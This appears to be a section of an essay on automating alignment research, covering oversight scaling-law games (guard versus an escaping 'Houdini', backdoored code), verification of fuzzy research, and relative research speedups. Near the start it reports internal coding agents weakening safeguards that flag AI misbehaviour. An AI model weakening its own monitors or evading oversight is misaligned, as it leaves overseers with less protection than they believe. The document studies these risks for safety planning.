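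An AI system doing safety research can also damage that work without any long-term plan to do so. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report in October, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Whatever the agents' reasons, people who relied on those safeguards would have had less protection than they thought. Developers who let agents do safety research should therefore prevent those agents from changing the systems that monitor them.

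The plan also needs very large numbers of agents to work together, and they may behave differently from one agent working alone. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A company that tested only one automated researcher before deploying ten thousand would not have tested the integrated system.

### Whether anyone can check the results

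*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI agents with no intention of sabotaging anything could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, leading a company to release a misaligned system. This could happen, it argues, because alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. People judge such work badly, so errors can pass unnoticed.

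Suppose agents run 500 experiments to find out whether a new model is honest. Reviewers check the code and the statistics and find no mistakes. But every experiment uses a scenario that the model can recognise as a test, and none of the reviewers thinks of this. All 500 results are correct, but the conclusion that the model will be honest in real use is wrong. Another 5,000 experiments of the same kind would make the conclusion more persuasive without revealing the error.

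Using more AI reviewers might not help, because copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things. Debate could help, but only if an opposing copy noticed and pointed out a weakness. A reviewer who understands the field and had no part in designing the experiments may be more useful than many who repeat the calculations.

Checking AI-written research is much easier in a field with clear standards, such as mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written results, many with computer-checkable versions. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. People found the error within a day because they agreed on what counts as a mistake. In alignment, a researcher who defined honesty slightly wrongly might not find out until a company had relied on the definition.

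Carlsmith's plan to start with experiments deals with part of this problem. But Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, notes that designing a good benchmark is often the hardest part of an experiment, and he thinks it is more like conceptual work than running the tests. If agents automate the rest of the experiment first, they could produce many results about the wrong quantities. Better measurements would then be among the most valuable things people could contribute.

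### When each generation oversees the next

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent, called Houdini, from getting past it. After playing many pairs of models against each other, they gave each model one rating as a guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the guard's chance of winning is:

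P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, and a guard 400 points behind has a 9% chance.

They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they estimated from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In their account, skill at a game stays flat until a player has enough general ability to play properly, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability stops helping. The slope can differ between guards and Houdinis, and if the guard's is steeper, oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

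The four games represent different oversight problems:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion.
- In Debate, the guard is the judge and both debaters are Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for a hidden fault in a program.
- In Wargames, the guard tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and another AI decides whether it got away.

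Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied together the guard's chances of winning at each step. More steps mean a smaller gap between each pair of models, but also more chances to fail.

For example, suppose a trusted model has to oversee a system 800 points above it in general ability. In this made-up game, each point of general ability adds a point of skill on either side, and the guard gets a 400-point bonus. With one step, the guard is 400 points behind. If oversight is split into four equal steps, each guard is only 200 points below its opponent in general ability, so the bonus puts it 200 points ahead.

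| Number of steps | Ability gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps give the best chance of success, but that chance is only one in three. The guard would win only 91% of the time even against an opponent of equal general ability, so a very long chain would almost certainly fail. Without the 400-point bonus, a single step would be best, with a 1% chance of success. Better oversight at each step would therefore help more than adding steps.

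For a final system 400 points above the first guard, Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates were lower for stronger final systems. Debate did best because judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did. But the experiment used simple debates and assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, so two models that cooperated could be much better at fooling the judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. When a program did work, the guard was no more likely to miss a fault hidden by a stronger model. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that skill at hiding faults wasn't growing with ability, at least among the models tested.

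A safety case shouldn't use these percentages directly. The models are now old, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. Houdini was also instructed to get past the guard in every game, whereas a real system might have no such aim. If there were a 90% chance that a system wasn't trying to get past its guard, and the guard stopped 52% of attempts, the chance of avoiding sabotage would be about 95%. A developer could also use several kinds of oversight at each step instead of one. However, the games don't count honest mistakes, which could also pass from one generation to the next.

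### Whether safety research speeds up as much

The plan has to work before dangerous systems arrive, but the AI systems doing alignment research can also make those systems arrive sooner. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gives the best outside measurement of this speedup in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

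METR was very uncertain about what this meant. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks and may not apply to research with vaguer goals.

Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

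Nobody has published a similar measurement for alignment research. OpenAI reports that the workweeks its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. But it attributes the rise to new hires, staff who changed jobs and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, and the figure measures effort, not results.

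Cotton-Barratt expects empirical alignment research to speed up alongside capability research, because both need nearly the same skills. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, which has no reliable signal of progress for training an AI system. A reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly objected that companies can eventually measure capabilities by whether their products earn money, but have to judge alignment partly by human opinion. The reader added that companies can recover from a failed attempt to improve capabilities, but may get no second attempt after a serious alignment failure.

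If AI speeds up capability research but only part of alignment research, an alignment plan with time to spare could finish late. Suppose that, without this speedup, dangerous AI is four years away and alignment needs three years of work, half empirical and half conceptual. If AI makes capability and empirical alignment research 1.9 times as fast but doesn't speed up conceptual research, the dangerous system arrives in about 2.1 years and the alignment work takes about 2.3. A plan that would have finished a year early now finishes about two months late. Modest help with the slowest part could prevent this. In this example, making the conceptual work about 15% faster would be enough to meet the deadline.

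Companies can also give safety research a larger share of their people and computing power, but this has to be a deliberate choice. According to OpenAI's September report, the company restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. The restriction slowed one line of work, but most of the freed computing power went to other training and experiments when it could have gone to alignment.

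OpenAI accepts that it can't assume safety research will keep up. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A slowdown would help this plan only if automated alignment research continued during it.

### One source for every missing component

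Automated research has an advantage over the other agendas because it could supply the parts they lack. The debate safety case needs a way to show that debaters aren't holding back. Guaranteed safe AI needs better world models and specifications, and interpretability needs ways to find hidden aims. A good automated researcher could work on all of these, and if one method failed, it could try another. Companies will use AI to make their models more capable anyway, so safety researchers who refused the same help would fall further behind.

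The objection is that all these agendas would then depend on one assumption, that the AI's research can be trusted. If the same model wrote the specification for one plan, designed the tests for another and trained the monitor for a third, one subtle mistake could weaken all three, even if they looked like backups for one another. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes may make people complacent, leaving little room for recovery if the research later fails.

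An example shows when the objection outweighs the advantage. Suppose there are three agendas and only one needs to succeed. Each agenda has a 20% chance of success if people work on it. If AI works on it instead, the chance is 50% if the AI is trustworthy and zero if it is not. There is a 60% chance that the AI is trustworthy, and the outcomes are otherwise independent.

| Who does the work | Chance that at least one agenda succeeds |
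|---|---|
| People on all three | 49% |
| AI on one, people on two | 55% |
| AI on two, people on one | 56% |
| AI on all three | 53% |

Using AI improves the odds, but it is better to keep at least one agenda independent of it. With these numbers, handing over all three is best only if the chance that the AI is trustworthy exceeds about 73%. The human-led agenda also helps only if the company keeps funding it and can recognise that it has worked. A convincing but mistaken AI result could make managers complacent and lead them to cancel the human-led agenda as unnecessary.

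The objection is more serious for some components than for others. A proof checker can confirm an AI-written proof about debate, although people still have to check that the theorem is the one they need. People can also compare an AI-designed method for finding jailbreaks with human attackers. For these components, the gain in speed easily outweighs the added dependence. The objection is more serious for an exploration guarantee or a definition of harm, because people would have to trust the AI's judgement where their own is weakest.

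Developers can measure some of that weakness before handing over the work. They could plant realistic errors in AI-written alignment papers, both faulty code and bad assumptions, and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers caught nearly all the coding errors but only a third of the bad assumptions, developers would have good reason to automate the experiments and keep people in charge of interpreting the results.
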